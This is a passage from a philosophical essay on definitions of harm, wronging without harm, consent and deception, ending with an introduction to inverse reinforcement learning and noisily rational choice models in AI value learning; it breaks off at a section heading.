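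The result is even stranger if the second attack would have been worse. Rabenberg imagines that Jim breaks his arm, but that if Jim hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. Anyone who also defines benefit counterfactually has to conclude that Jim benefited him. Rabenberg finds this absurd, although he grants that he might be somewhat glad to have only a fracture. *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, by Johansson and Risberg, gives a similar case in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes but would otherwise have sprayed both. The Joker could also have left Batman alone, so it is hard to see spraying only one eye as a favour.

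The victim's preferences do not solve the problem by themselves, because they are comparative too. The man with the broken jaw would much rather not be punched, but he may be indifferent between the stranger's punch and the second attacker's. To explain why the stranger harmed him, we would need a reason to compare the stranger's punch with no punch rather than with the second attacker's.

### Batman's golf clubs

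Bradley raised the opposite worry, that the counterfactual account classifies some harmless acts as harmful. In his example, Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin, then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman's decision harmed Robin. Yet Robin has lost nothing and is just as well off as if Batman had never thought of him.

Philosophers disagree about whether Batman's decision harms Robin. According to Johansson and Risberg, Neil Feit and Hanna hold that it does, while Bradley and Duncan Purves hold that it does not. Robin's preferences don't seem to settle the question. If he had longed for the clubs all year, Batman's change of mind would be a greater pity, but most people would probably still call it a disappointment rather than a harm. They might think differently if Batman had promised him the clubs, but Robin's complaint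 would then be based on the promise.

### Two events together, and two things compared

Feit (2023), in *Bad things*, keeps the counterfactual account and adds *plural harm*, in which two or more events together harm someone although none does so alone. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) describes the condition Feit defends, which is that the events must form the smallest group whose absence would have left the victim better off. In the case of the jaw, the victim would have been unhurt if neither the stranger nor the second attacker had set out to hit him, so their two actions together harm him. Requiring the smallest group excludes irrelevant events, such as a dog barking across the street.

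On this view the victim is harmed, but by a pair of events that includes the conduct of someone who never touched him. That doesn't explain very well why he would naturally complain about the stranger who hit him. Plural harm also fails to exclude the case of Batman's golf clubs. Feit accepts that Batman's decision not to give them away is harmful, and questions the usual view that there are strong reasons against harming as such. These positions are consistent, since hardly anyone has a strong reason to give away golf clubs. But they give harm a smaller role in moral theory, and Folland, in *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023), argues that Feit's defence of this reduced role fails.

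Another difficulty concerns what harm gives a person reason to do. Johansson and Risberg describe a case in which Batman has four buttons in front of him, and we can add numbers to it.

| Button | Batman's well-being | What he would press otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 95 | Button 1 |
| 3 | 10 | Button 4 |
| 4 | 5 | – |

Pressing button 2 would harm him, because he would otherwise have 100, while pressing button 3 would benefit him, because he would otherwise have 5. Yet he has no reason to press button 3 instead of button 2. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argue that a harmful act can't leave someone much better off than a beneficial alternative would, and that appealing to plural harm does not solve this problem for the counterfactual account.

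Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, makes the comparison explicit. His *contrastive account* has two conditions for saying that a person suffers harm:

1. One event, rather than a specified alternative, causes one outcome rather than another.
2. The actual outcome leaves the person worse off than the other outcome would have.

On this definition, the stranger's punch harms the man compared with nobody attacking him, but not compared with the second attacker's punch. Batman's decision harms Robin compared with handing over the clubs, but not compared with never having bought them. Northcott accepts that there is no fact about harm apart from such comparisons, and that the same event can harm a person on one comparison and not on another. Whether an event harms someone also depends on which effect we choose. In an example Northcott takes from Matthew Hanser, a man's legs shatter in an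 accident and he receives bionic ones that work better. The accident harms him if we consider his well-being that week and benefits him if we consider the following years.

In Northcott's account, preferences matter mainly for measuring well-being, but the victim's own ranking might also suggest which alternative to use as the contrast. Georgette Malette ranked recovering with a blood transfusion below both recovering without one and dying without one. If her ranking matches her well-being, the transfusion leaves her worse off than either alternative. If being alive is better for her than being dead, whatever she prefers, the transfusion harms her only compared with recovery without blood, which the doctor didn't think he could provide.

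Johansson and Risberg object that wrongness is not relative in this way, because a person must either act or not, and cannot act relative to one comparison but not another. They also offer a counterexample in which Batman gives Robin one golf club when he could have given him a better set of two, or nothing. Giving the club rather than nothing causes Robin to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number, since zero is even. If the closest world in which Robin owns an even number is the one where he gets the better set, the definition implies that giving him one club rather than nothing harmed him.

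Northcott could probably answer that nobody has reason to describe the outcome as an odd number of clubs. The objection about wrongness is harder to answer, because somebody has to choose the contrast, and the stranger and his victim will choose different ones. Alastair Norcross defends the related view that facts about harm depend on context, but *Some Acts Really Harm* argues that facts of the form "this act harms this person" are secure in many cases.

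### Losing something and being badly off

Other philosophers define harming as causing a person to be in a bad state. According to *What it means for an event to harm*, this *causal account* has been less prominent than the counterfactual one but has lately received more attention. Its defenders have to say what a bad state is. If the state must be bad in itself, then on this account painlessly killing a recluse in her sleep does not harm her, because it causes no such state. If a bad state means being worse off than before, the account has difficulty explaining how a mother harms her recovering son by drugging him so that he stays as ill as he already was, a case in Johansson and Risberg.

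Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, thinks that much of the trouble comes from confusing harm with harming. Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose. We can ask whether Bob is in a harmed state, and we can ask whether Ann put him there. Unruh answers only the question about Bob's state. A person suffers harm, on her *hybrid account*, if and only if at least one of these is true:

1. The person suffers ill-being, meaning that life is going badly rather than just less well.
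2. The person's well-being is lower than it was before.

She needs both conditions. A professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug and loses a few points has lost something, but is still very clever and so not badly off. A patient born with a painful condition is badly off, but has never been better off. Counterfactual theories also have difficulty with people who could not have been born without their suffering. *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* (Steinbock and McClamrock, 1994) concluded that a child could rarely meet the conditions in Feinberg's theory for claiming its own existence as an injury, and suggested appealing to parents' responsibilities instead.

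Unruh's account gives the expected answers about the jaw and the golf clubs. The man in the jaw case is harmed because he is in pain, however many other attackers were waiting. Robin is not harmed, because he is neither badly off nor worse off than he was. If Ann stops an ambulance on its way to Bob, who is in pain, he suffers harm, but if she stops the van bringing his Christmas present, he only misses a benefit. Unruh says Bob also only misses a benefit if Ann prevents him from buying what would have been a winning lottery ticket, though Unruh agrees that Ann's conduct is objectionable.

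A person can therefore be in a harmed state and a benefited state at the same time. When a fairy's potion reduces Cinderella's toothache without curing it, her remaining pain is a harm and its reduction is a benefit. Unruh warns against adding the two up, because they are measured from different baselines.

But victims usually care about harming as well as harm. The man with the broken jaw already knows that he is badly off, and he wants to know what the stranger has to answer for. Unruh suggests that counterfactual comparisons may help to settle this, in which case preemption is still a problem, but for the account of harming rather than the account of harm. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry drew a similar distinction in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003). He held that we should define harm by comparison with the victim's past, but that courts should often set compensation by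 asking what would have happened without the injury.

Preferences enter the hybrid account through the theories of well-being and ill-being that go with it. On the aversion view of ill-being, for example, people suffer harm whenever something they are averse to happens, even if it leaves them no worse off than before.

### The shortest definition, and the proposal to do without one

Johansson and Risberg suggest that philosophers have been making the task too hard. On their *negative-influence account*, an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects that person's well-being. They do not analyse "adversely affects", but they think we understand it well enough to see that it isn't just a counterfactual notion. A stock-market crash can damage the economy even if another crash would have happened without it. Likewise, the stranger's punch adversely affects the man's life despite the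 second attacker.

The account does not settle whether Batman's decision harms Robin. Johansson and Risberg count this in its favour, because the case is unclear, and it is equally unclear whether the decision adversely affects Robin's well-being. A critic may feel that a definition should help when we are unsure. The verdict about the second attacker is also hard to check independently, because people who doubt that the stranger harmed the man will presumably doubt that the stranger adversely affected him.

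In one of their cases, Robin strongly desires not to wear synthetic fibres but does wear them, with no further effects. Suppose the bad thing for him is the combination of wearing them and wanting not to. Then wearing them harms him by being part of something bad, without causing any bad state. If this theory of well-being is correct, reading the landlady's diary against her wishes could harm her in the same way, even though it has no effect on her. The case shows how acting against a preference could itself be a harm, but only on the assumption of a desire theory that counts such preferences.

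Bradley drew a more drastic conclusion from the failures of earlier definitions. He thought the notion of harm was too messy for serious ethical theory and said it should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. We could still say that the man is in pain, that his life would have gone better without the punch, that he didn't want to be punched and that the stranger violated his rights. These facts may be all we need to explain what was wrong with the punch. Anyone who relies on Mill's principle would have to decide which of them should replace harm, which is roughly the choice Feinberg faced.

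### Harm as a condition at odds with the will

Shiffrin does not define harm by comparison. She starts from the idea that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more than providing benefits of similar or even greater size, and she doubts that comparative definitions can explain why. The challenge, according to a passage quoted in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that it is not clear why a loss should matter more than a gain if people end up in identical positions.

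The difference is clearest when nobody can ask the person affected. A rescuer may often inflict a smaller harm on an unconscious woman to save her from a greater one, but a surgeon may not break a healthy patient's arm without her consent, even to give her some great advantage. Shiffrin thinks the patient could still demand compensation for the harm even if she was glad of the advantage afterwards, whereas the rescued woman could not reasonably demand it. She infers that people who want to refuse protection from harm have a greater responsibility to make their wishes known. Malette had done so by carrying a card.

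In her 1999 paper on wrongful life, Shiffrin described harms as conditions that create a "significant chasm or conflict" between a person's will and her circumstances. Her later version, as Rabenberg quotes it, covers states "antithetical or foreign" enough to a person to produce a substantial clash with her will. On this view, pain is a harm because it intrudes on her, and death is a harm because it ends her ability to exercise her will. Harm doesn't depend on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so the man's broken jaw is a harm no matter who was waiting around the corner. Robin is presumably not harmed by going without Batman's clubs, since life without them is not foreign to him.

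On Shiffrin's account, the victim's preference is part of what makes a condition a harm, but not every unfulfilled preference counts. Much depends on how important the aim is to the person, what blocked it, and how completely. She suggests that losing a competition is often no harm, because someone who really wants to compete has accepted a process in which he may lose. By this reasoning, an unsuccessful job applicant is disappointed but not harmed, provided he wanted to enter a contest and not simply to have a salary. On her view, a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars is not harmed either, though Rabenberg finds this strange.

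Shiffrin also borrows an example from Scanlon, in which people would rather build a religious monument than eat properly. We may reasonably give them food and decline to pay for the monument, even though they would prefer the reverse. She describes the food as preventing harm and the monument as a pure benefit. But if these people have willingly accepted hunger for the sake of their god, hunger may not be at odds with their will. Shiffrin may be counting it as a harm because it is painful or disabling, whatever they think of it, in which case conflict with the will does not fully explain why it is a harm.

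Rabenberg raises several objections of this kind. One is that we can harm mice, though they probably have no wills. Shiffrin replies that such damage is harm in an extended sense and that she is interested in the notion of harm that matters most in moral theory. Rabenberg answers that animals suffer death and mutilation, and that both matter a great deal in moral theory.

In another of Rabenberg's cases, someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and then restores it. He thinks this harms you, even though nothing conflicts with your will. Someone who thinks harm requires such a conflict can reply that you *would* object if you were awake, but that reply does not cover a masochist who injures himself exactly as he wishes, or Bob, who is so severely depressed that he wants nothing and is not disposed to want anything. Rabenberg thinks that breaking Bob's arm obviously harms him.

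The case of Bob is the most serious problem for accounts that define harm by a victim's preferences, because they give the least protection to someone whose illness has taken away his power to object. Shiffrin might say that pain is alien to Bob even if he forms no wish about it, but she would be changing the definition of harm if the pain didn't have to conflict with anything he wills.

Rabenberg also argues that a conflict with the will isn't enough for harm, giving the example of a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud. The child minds very much, but the parent does not harm her. This objection seems weaker, because Shiffrin requires a severe conflict and says that many obstacles do no harm, so she can treat an interrupted game as too minor to be a harm. But she would have to say more about a child who minded terribly.

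Elizabeth Harman's account of harm makes no reference to the victim's will or preferences. As Shiffrin describes it, harmful states are those worse in some respect than a healthy bodily state, such as cuts, burns, disease, pain and early death. The account easily covers the cases of Bob and the mice. Shiffrin objects that many harms don't affect health, and that the account probably misses what is harmful about rape. A theory based only on the victim's body also implies that little about Malette's transfusion was harmful except the needle mark.

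The table applies the definitions to the broken jaw (with no second attacker), the kidney donor, and Malette's transfusion (assuming it saved her life).

| Account | Where preferences enter | Unwanted loss: the jaw | Wanted loss: the kidney | Unwanted benefit: the transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg, both senses together | Through interests; consent also matters | Harm | No harm, because she consented | Harm only if it also set back her interests |
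| Counterfactual, with or without Feit's addition | Through the theory of well-being | Harm | Harm to health; overall, only if her life would have gone better otherwise | Overall harm only if dying would have been better for her |
| Northcott | Through the theory of well-being | Harm, compared with no attack | Harm to health, compared with not donating | Depends on the contrast and on how we rank her survival |
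| Unruh | Through the theories of well-being and ill-being | Harm | Harm so far as she is in pain or has lost well-being | Harm in her distress, though not in her recovery |
| Johansson and Risberg | Through the theory of well-being | Harm | Harm only if it adversely affects her well-being | Harm only if it adversely affects her well-being |
| Harman | Not at all | Harm | Harm to her body | No harm beyond the needle |
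| Shiffrin | Directly, through the will | Harm | Harm only where the result clashes with her will, as pain might | Harm if her new condition is foreign enough to her |

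## Rights, consent and wronging without harm

A stranger lets himself into a house while its owner is at work, sleeps in her bed for an hour and leaves. He damages nothing, and nobody ever finds out. Most people think he has wronged her, but on most definitions of harm he has not harmed her, because she feels no pain, loses nothing and lives as she would have if he had never come.

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein used a case like this in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) to argue that liberals should abandon Mill's harm principle. Just after stating that principle, Mill wrote that each individual is "sovereign" over his own body and mind, and Ripstein builds a rival *sovereignty principle* on that remark. On a rights-based reading of the nap, owning the bed means deciding who may use it, and the stranger made that decision for the owner even though he carefully smoothed the sheets.

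A desire theorist may answer that he did harm her, by frustrating her wish to keep strangers out of her bed. But perhaps she had never thought about it and would have said yes if he had asked. He still should have asked, though many people will think he wronged her less.

The law of trespass works in much the same way. In an 1835 North Carolina case reprinted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man took a surveyor onto someone else's unfenced land and surveyed part of it without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this was no trespass. The appeal court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass, and that any injury to the land may affect only the damages.

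### The harm theorist's reply

James Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, defends a version of Mill's principle while accepting that the nap is a harmless wrong. He thinks the case refutes the claim that the state may criminalise only harmful conduct, but not the claim that it may criminalise conduct only if the ban will probably prevent harm. If one country forbids all trespass and another forbids only harmful trespass, more people in the second will enter houses they think are empty, and some of those houses will be occupied. Some owners there will spend money on security that they could have spent on something better, and others who cannot afford it will feel less at ease at home. So a ban on harmless trespass would probably prevent harm, though Edwards adds that lawmakers must also consider whether it is proportionate and what else might work.

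Hamish Stewart objects that this kind of defence fails to take the individual victim seriously. The owner's complaint is about what happened in her bedroom, and Edwards seems to answer it by predicting what would happen in other people's houses. Edwards replies that his principle is meant to limit the criminal law, not to explain her complaint. He thinks the criminal law needs a limit because it is almost certain to harm some people who do not deserve it. He can add that the state may punish only moral wrongs, and that the nap is one whatever its effects. This is a good defence of his principle, but it does not explain why the nap is wrong.

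The harm theorist could instead measure harm against what a person is entitled to. The owner is entitled to a bed that only her guests sleep in, so the stranger has left her worse off than she should be. But then, as on Raz's view, we have to know her rights before we can say he harmed her. Victor Tadros argues in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* (2011) that neither harm nor sovereignty supplies a valid principle for deciding what to criminalise, though he thinks each contains part of the truth.

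Rights also help explain how an act can wrong a victim who would have suffered the same fate anyway. David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum defend the counterfactual account of harm in *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*. They accept that killing a man who is about to die does not, on balance, leave him worse off, but add that it might still violate his rights. The man with the broken jaw can likewise complain that the stranger had no right to hit him, without proving that nobody else would have done so.

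### What a victim could agree to

Rights theorists still have to say which rights people have and why. Immanuel Kant suggested one way to find out in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In his example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he never will. Kant argues that the borrower treats the lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing. If the lender knew the promise was false, he would not be accepting a promise at all.

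The word "merely" is important. Edwards quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who points out that a traveller uses a ticket-seller as a means of getting a ticket, much as he would use a machine. This is unobjectionable so long as he also respects the seller as a person with projects of his own. Paying is compatible with that respect, but punching the seller and taking a ticket is not.

Kant's test has little to do with the strength of anyone's preferences. Suppose the lender is so fond of the borrower that he would happily have given him the money. The borrower took nothing the lender wanted to keep, but the lie still prevented the lender from deciding whether to make a gift. Even if the borrower needs the money so badly that a preference utilitarian would approve of the lie, the lender still cannot agree to it.

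Taken literally, the test condemns too much. It would condemn Mill's onlooker, who seizes a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, because the man has no more chance to agree than the lender did. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), instead asked whether a person could *rationally* consent if he knew the relevant facts and had the choice. The man at the bridge could. But perhaps so could Georgette Malette, the Jehovah's Witness whose doctor gave her blood against her written instructions. Parfit believed that people's reasons do not depend on what they happen to want, so she may have had good enough reasons to live, whatever she thought of them. To protect her refusal, we have to add that some acts require a person's *actual* consent, and specify which ones.

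Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. A principle that allowed the nap might let people use each other's homes whenever they can do so without leaving a trace. The owner has a good reason to reject it, even though this particular nap left her no worse off. A home is valuable partly because its owner knows who is in it, and under this principle she never would. The stranger's only reason to reject a ban is that he would have to sleep somewhere else. In an example of Feinberg's, a hiker breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The hiker has a much better reason to reject a ban, and few people would blame him, though Feinberg thought he would owe the owner compensation.

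This resembles Edwards's comparison of two countries, because both philosophers consider the effects of permitting such naps in general, not just the effects of one nap. Edwards counts harm to anybody, whereas Scanlon's owner objects on her own behalf, which makes it easier to understand how the nap wrongs her. A critic may suspect that her objection seems reasonable only because we already believe she has a right to the bed. Scanlon can answer that people have reasons to want control over where they sleep, and that these reasons do not presuppose a right.

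Scanlon does not add up people's preferences. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines that heavy equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones is suffering painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him at once is to interrupt the broadcast of a football match that huge numbers of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many viewers there are, since no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. The same reasoning applies to the victim of the 101 onlookers, since no single onlooker has an objection as serious as hers. Even an onlooker whose desire was stronger than hers would not necessarily have a stronger claim, because wanting something intensely does not make it reasonable to demand it.

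Scanlon has more difficulty when numbers do seem to matter. If we can save either one stranger or five, each of the six has the same complaint about being left to die. He suggests that the additional people break the tie, but some critics think this amounts to adding up complaints, which his view rules out.

### Wanting something and permitting it

Preferences can change while a person's rights stay the same. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt point out in *Wronging Oneself* that a patient who lets a dentist drill her teeth cannot later demand an apology, but she could if she had merely wanted the drilling and he had gone ahead without asking.

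Suppose a man hopes that his nephew will one day have his piano but has not yet offered it. If the nephew takes it while his uncle is away, the uncle gets an outcome he wanted, but the nephew wrongs him by taking the piano without permission. In the opposite case, a novelist lets a biographer quote her letters but hopes he won't. She would rather give permission than refuse it, perhaps because she dislikes censorship. If he quotes the letters, he acts against her preference without wronging her.

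In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) give two reasons for caring about people's choices. The first is that making one's own decisions is usually good for a person, because people tend to know their own interests and often enjoy deciding for themselves. The second is that competent adults have a right to decide what others may do to their bodies, even when their choice is bad for them. A patient may refuse a treatment that would help him, or volunteer for research that will do him no good.

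A comparison by DeGrazia and Millum shows how little can be inferred about consent from a person's preferences. A robber says "Your money or your life!" and his victim hands over the money. A surgeon honestly tells a patient that he will die without an operation, and the patient agrees to it. Both men choose what they prefer to death, but only the patient gives valid consent. DeGrazia and Millum explain the difference by comparing each proposal with how well off the man *should* be. The robber's victim has a right to keep both his money and his life, whereas the surgeon did not create the danger and is offering to remove it.

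They apply the same comparison to a public-sector pharmacist who will not dispense a medicine without a bribe. A patient who refuses to pay is no worse off than if he had never gone to the pharmacy, but he is worse off than he should be. This seems right, but it means we need to know what rights people have before we can tell whether they have freely waived them.

Someone can also have a complaint about an arrangement that he wanted and accepted. In another of DeGrazia and Millum's examples, researchers want to infect healthy volunteers with malaria to test a drug. Studies like this usually pay several thousand pounds, but the researchers are recruiting where unemployment is high and realise they could get enough people for £500. The volunteers prefer £500 to nothing, and nobody has threatened or deceived them. DeGrazia and Millum think that if the low payment is wrong, it is wrong because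 it exploits the volunteers' poverty. Paying them less may therefore be worse than paying them more, even though ethics committees more often worry that a large payment will tempt people to ignore the risks.

### When every option harms the same person

In *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, Graham (2023) discusses a case in which the victim's preference may determine what others are permitted to do. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the case has three versions that differ in what a bystander can do.

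- In *Turn*, he can turn the trolley onto another person, killing her.
- In *Hurl*, he can hurl her at the trolley, which will stop it but paralyse her.
- In *TurnHurl*, he can do either.

Graham thinks the bystander may turn the trolley in Turn, killing the woman, but may not hurl her in Hurl, although that would paralyse her rather than kill her. In TurnHurl, where the bystander can do either, Graham thinks he may hurl her but may not turn the trolley. Frances Kamm named this *secondary permissibility*, because the option of killing the woman makes it permissible to paralyse her.

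Theron Pummer thinks the bystander needs the victim's *contrastive consent* to hurl her rather than run her over. She could refuse to permit either act and still say, "You may hurl me at the trolley rather than turn it onto me." Graham replies that nobody talks like this. She might well order the bystander to do neither, and to hurl her if he is going to do one of them, but that is a command rather than a permission. Graham thinks the bystander may hurl her even without this command if he knows she would rather be paralysed than killed.

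She also doesn't need to prefer paralysis to death. If she is indifferent, Graham thinks the bystander should still choose the smaller harm. At most, she must not prefer death to paralysis. Graham suggests that a preference for death could make it wrong to hurl her and permissible to turn the trolley onto her. But if hurling her would only break her arm, he thinks the bystander may not kill her even if she would prefer to die.

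| What she prefers | What the bystander may do |
|---|---|
| Paralysis to death | Hurl her |
| Neither to the other | Hurl her |
| Death to paralysis | Perhaps turn the trolley, but not hurl her |
| Death to a broken arm, where hurling would only break her arm | Hurl her |

Her preference therefore has a limited role. She most wants the bystander to leave her alone, but in Turn that preference does not stop him killing her. In Hurl she is protected whether or not she has thought about it. Her ranking of the two options may settle the matter only when both are available.

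Malette's refusal and the broken arm case require different things of other people. To respect Malette's refusal, the doctor only had to withhold blood, whereas the bystander would have to kill a woman to spare her a broken arm. We can hold that the woman's preference is not enough to justify killing her without holding that it counts for less because it is strange, or that others may ignore a refusal they find unreasonable.

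Pummer's case for contrastive consent depends on the claim that using someone as a means is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect, unless they consent. Hurling the woman uses her body to stop the trolley, whereas her death in Turn is a side effect. Graham tests this claim with a trolley that will only break somebody's toe if nobody intervenes. One button would divert it and kill A as a side effect, and another would stop it by hurling B into its path, paralysing him. Pressing either is plainly wrong, but Graham is sure that a conscientious person would rather paralyse B than kill A. He also supposes that each button has the same tiny chance of causing its harm, and thinks that however small that chance is, pressing the first is never acceptable when pressing the second isn't.

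These examples count against the idea that paralysing a person as a means is worse than killing one as a side effect. But they do not show that using a person adds no wrong, because death is worse than paralysis and that difference may outweigh the extra wrong. When Graham compares killing B as a means with killing A as a side effect, he can say only that he sees no reason to prefer one to the other, which will not convince someone who does see a reason.

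### Consent in a utilitarian sum

A utilitarian can treat consent as evidence of what is good for people, or as a practice that makes them feel secure, but neither view gives consent any weight in itself. This makes self-sacrifice hard for a utilitarian to account for. Suppose a woman can give up something worth 10 to her so that a stranger gains something worth 6. The total falls by 4, so an act-utilitarian has to call the sacrifice wrong. Most people would call it generous, perhaps foolishly so, but they would object if someone took the same thing from her without asking.

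Michael Slote thought cases like this showed that different moral rules apply to how we treat ourselves and how we treat other people. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt think consent explains the difference. A man who pours hot coffee into his own mouth has decided to do so, which is like agreeing to let a friend pour it. On their view, he has a right against himself but normally waives it by deciding to act. Similarly, if the woman asks a friend to carry out the sacrifice, the friend does not seem to wrong her.

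Christopher Meacham's *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent*, in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2022), concerns the relation between consent and self-sacrifice. A utilitarian who wanted consent to matter in itself could calculate total utility twice, once counting everyone and once leaving out the losses of anyone who has agreed to have them left out. An act would be permissible if it had the highest total in either calculation.

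| Choice | Everyone included | Her loss omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Make the sacrifice | −4 | +6 |
| Keep what she has | 0 | 0 |

She may then do either. We still need the first calculation, because if we used only the second, she would have a duty to make the sacrifice as soon as she agreed to leave out her own loss.

Refusing consent usually forbids an act, but this allows the landlady's consent only to permit acts that lower the total, not her refusal to forbid acts that raise it. Her lodger may still read her diary whenever he gains more from it than she loses. The utilitarian could add a veto for anyone who refuses, but then one person could block something that mattered far more to everybody else, and the resulting view would hardly seem utilitarian.

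### Agreeing because of a lie

Someone offers to dye a friend's hair chestnut brown, and she agrees. The dye is really pink. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that she has not consented to what happens, since she gave permission only for chestnut and the pink was a *deal breaker*. By this he means a feature that would make her unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. He applies the same idea to people who lie to get someone into bed:

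1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without their morally valid consent.
2. Anyone who deceives another person into sex, by hiding a deal breaker, has sex without that consent.
3. So deceiving another person into sex is seriously wrong.

Dougherty knows this conclusion is unpopular. Many people think lying about one's job or romantic intentions is sleazy but no worse. He begins with a dating website's finding that its users, on average, claim to be two inches taller and to earn $20,000 more than one would expect.

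Alan Wertheimer offers an alternative to the first premise, explaining the seriousness of such wrongs mainly by harm, especially the distress that an act is likely to cause. Dougherty answers with the example of a comatose patient who is sexually assaulted and never learns of it. The assault may cause no injury or distress, yet it is seriously wrong, and our confidence in this does not depend on how often such assaults are discovered. Harm can still make a wrong worse, as when a trespasser also ruins the flower beds.

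The assault and the nap are both wrongs that may do no harm, but the assault is far more serious. Dougherty's explanation is that people care more about controlling who touches them than who walks on their lawn. What people want may therefore affect how strong a right is, even when someone can violate that right without frustrating a particular wish. He leaves open whether control over sexual contact matters because people happen to value it or for some reason that would hold even if they did not.

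The second premise is more controversial. Victoria, a hippie, makes clear that she will sleep only with someone who shares her love of nature and peace. Chloe was a soldier in a war zone and likes animals "only to eat or to hunt", but she pretends to have been a humanitarian and an animal lover, and they spend the night together. Many people will say that Victoria did consent, because she was wrong only about a minor matter. Dougherty replies that Victoria gets to decide what is minor. What she permitted depends partly on what she would have refused, so preferences help determine the limits of consent even though consent is not a preference.

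That could make it easy to wrong people by accident, since nobody announces all their deal breakers. Dougherty accepts that someone who is reasonably unaware of a deal breaker may seriously wrong another person without being to blame.

Most people seem to have a less demanding idea of consent. Roseanna Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020) reports experiments using more than two dozen scenarios in which a person agrees to sex, surgery, medical research, a police search or a contract because of a lie. Most lay participants thought the deceived person had still consented.

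Dougherty would not be surprised by the finding about sex. He thinks people excuse sexual deception because they disapprove of some reasons for refusing a partner, and that we should test our judgements about sex against cases from the rest of life. But Sommers found the same pattern in those cases, which old-fashioned attitudes to sex cannot explain. Dougherty's definition of *morally valid* consent offers a better answer. He defines it as the consent someone must give for an act not to violate their rights. A participant who says that a deceived patient consented may mean only that she knowingly signed the form, and may still think that the surgeon wronged her, which would be compatible with Dougherty's view.

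### Consent that rests on an unjust upbringing

A person's reasons for agreeing may be troubling even without lies or threats. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, Richard Pettigrew's article on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes a visitor who admires an ornament and is offered it as a gift. The owner sincerely wants him to have it, but only because her family punished her as a child whenever she wanted anything for herself. Pettigrew thinks it is somewhat wrong for the visitor to take it, though less so than if she had not offered it, and much less so than if he had threatened her.

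Philosophers call preferences like hers *adaptive*. Her preference isn't wrong in itself, since generosity is usually admirable, and everyone's upbringing shapes their preferences. Pettigrew thinks that whether unjust pressure spoils consent depends on how the pressure worked. The owner learned to want nothing for herself because it was safer than pretending. In another of his cases, a seriously ill patient agrees to a very risky operation because everything she has read and heard since childhood has taught her that a life without productive work is worthless. The owner had little room to form other preferences, while the patient knew of few alternatives.

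Pettigrew contrasts this with the case of Holt, who never wanted children but has one under heavy pressure from society and a partner. As Holt pays attention to the child, games that once seemed dull become a way to bond, and Holt comes to value being a parent. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later consents to a second child, the consent is fully effective. The pressure was unjust, but it introduced Holt to parenthood and left Holt free to judge it.

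We might not be able to tell the difference in practice. Holt cannot undo having had a child, and Pettigrew himself notes that people sometimes come to prefer what they think they can get. A parent who learned to love the child through attention and one who adjusted to a situation they could not change might describe their feelings in the same words.

Doubting people's consent because they have suffered injustice is also risky. If the surgeon judges the patient's consent defective and does not operate, the patient loses a possible cure as well as whatever her upbringing took from her. DeGrazia and Millum hold that everyone above a certain threshold of competence has the same right to decide, including the right to decide badly. Pettigrew says only that the patient's consent is not completely effective, so his view does not require the surgeon to refuse. He thinks the patient lacks access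 to other ways of thinking, so the surgeon could begin by introducing her to people who have the same illness, no longer work, and do not regard their lives as worthless.

Malette's doctor had a similar worry about her refusal, since her family or her religion might have shaped it. But a defective refusal does not give a doctor permission to operate. If pressure spoils a competent patient's answer, the surgeon has no permission, whether she consented or refused. If she refused, all he can do is ask her again.

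## How systems that learn preferences treat people who object

A surgeon who doubts a patient's refusal can ask her again, but many AI systems never ask people directly what they want. Writing down everything people care about is very hard, so since about 2000 computer scientists have been building systems that infer it from what people do or from which of two answers they pick. This is called *value learning*. Each method learns from particular people, and someone who objects to what the system does may not be one of them.

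### Watching what people do

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and the machine learns by trial and error to act in ways that produce a high total. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would make those actions optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000.

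Suppose a delivery robot learns from a courier who cuts across a neighbour's garden to save two minutes. His route is optimal under a reward function that penalises delay but not crossing gardens. The neighbour hates people walking through her garden, but the method infers the courier's preferences, not hers. If she shouts at him and he starts going round, her objection affects the data, but only as something he avoids. The robot might learn to keep off the garden altogether, or only while she is at home.

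Nobody behaves optimally all the time, so researchers often assume that people are *noisily rational*. They usually choose the better option, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, make the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the value the action leads to and β measures how erratic the person is. For two options a and b with rewards r(a) and r(b), and β = 1, this gives

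P(a) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If the options are equally good, the person picks option a half the time. If a is better by 1, she picks it 73 percent of the time, and if it is better by 3, 95 percent.

### Giving in and wanting to

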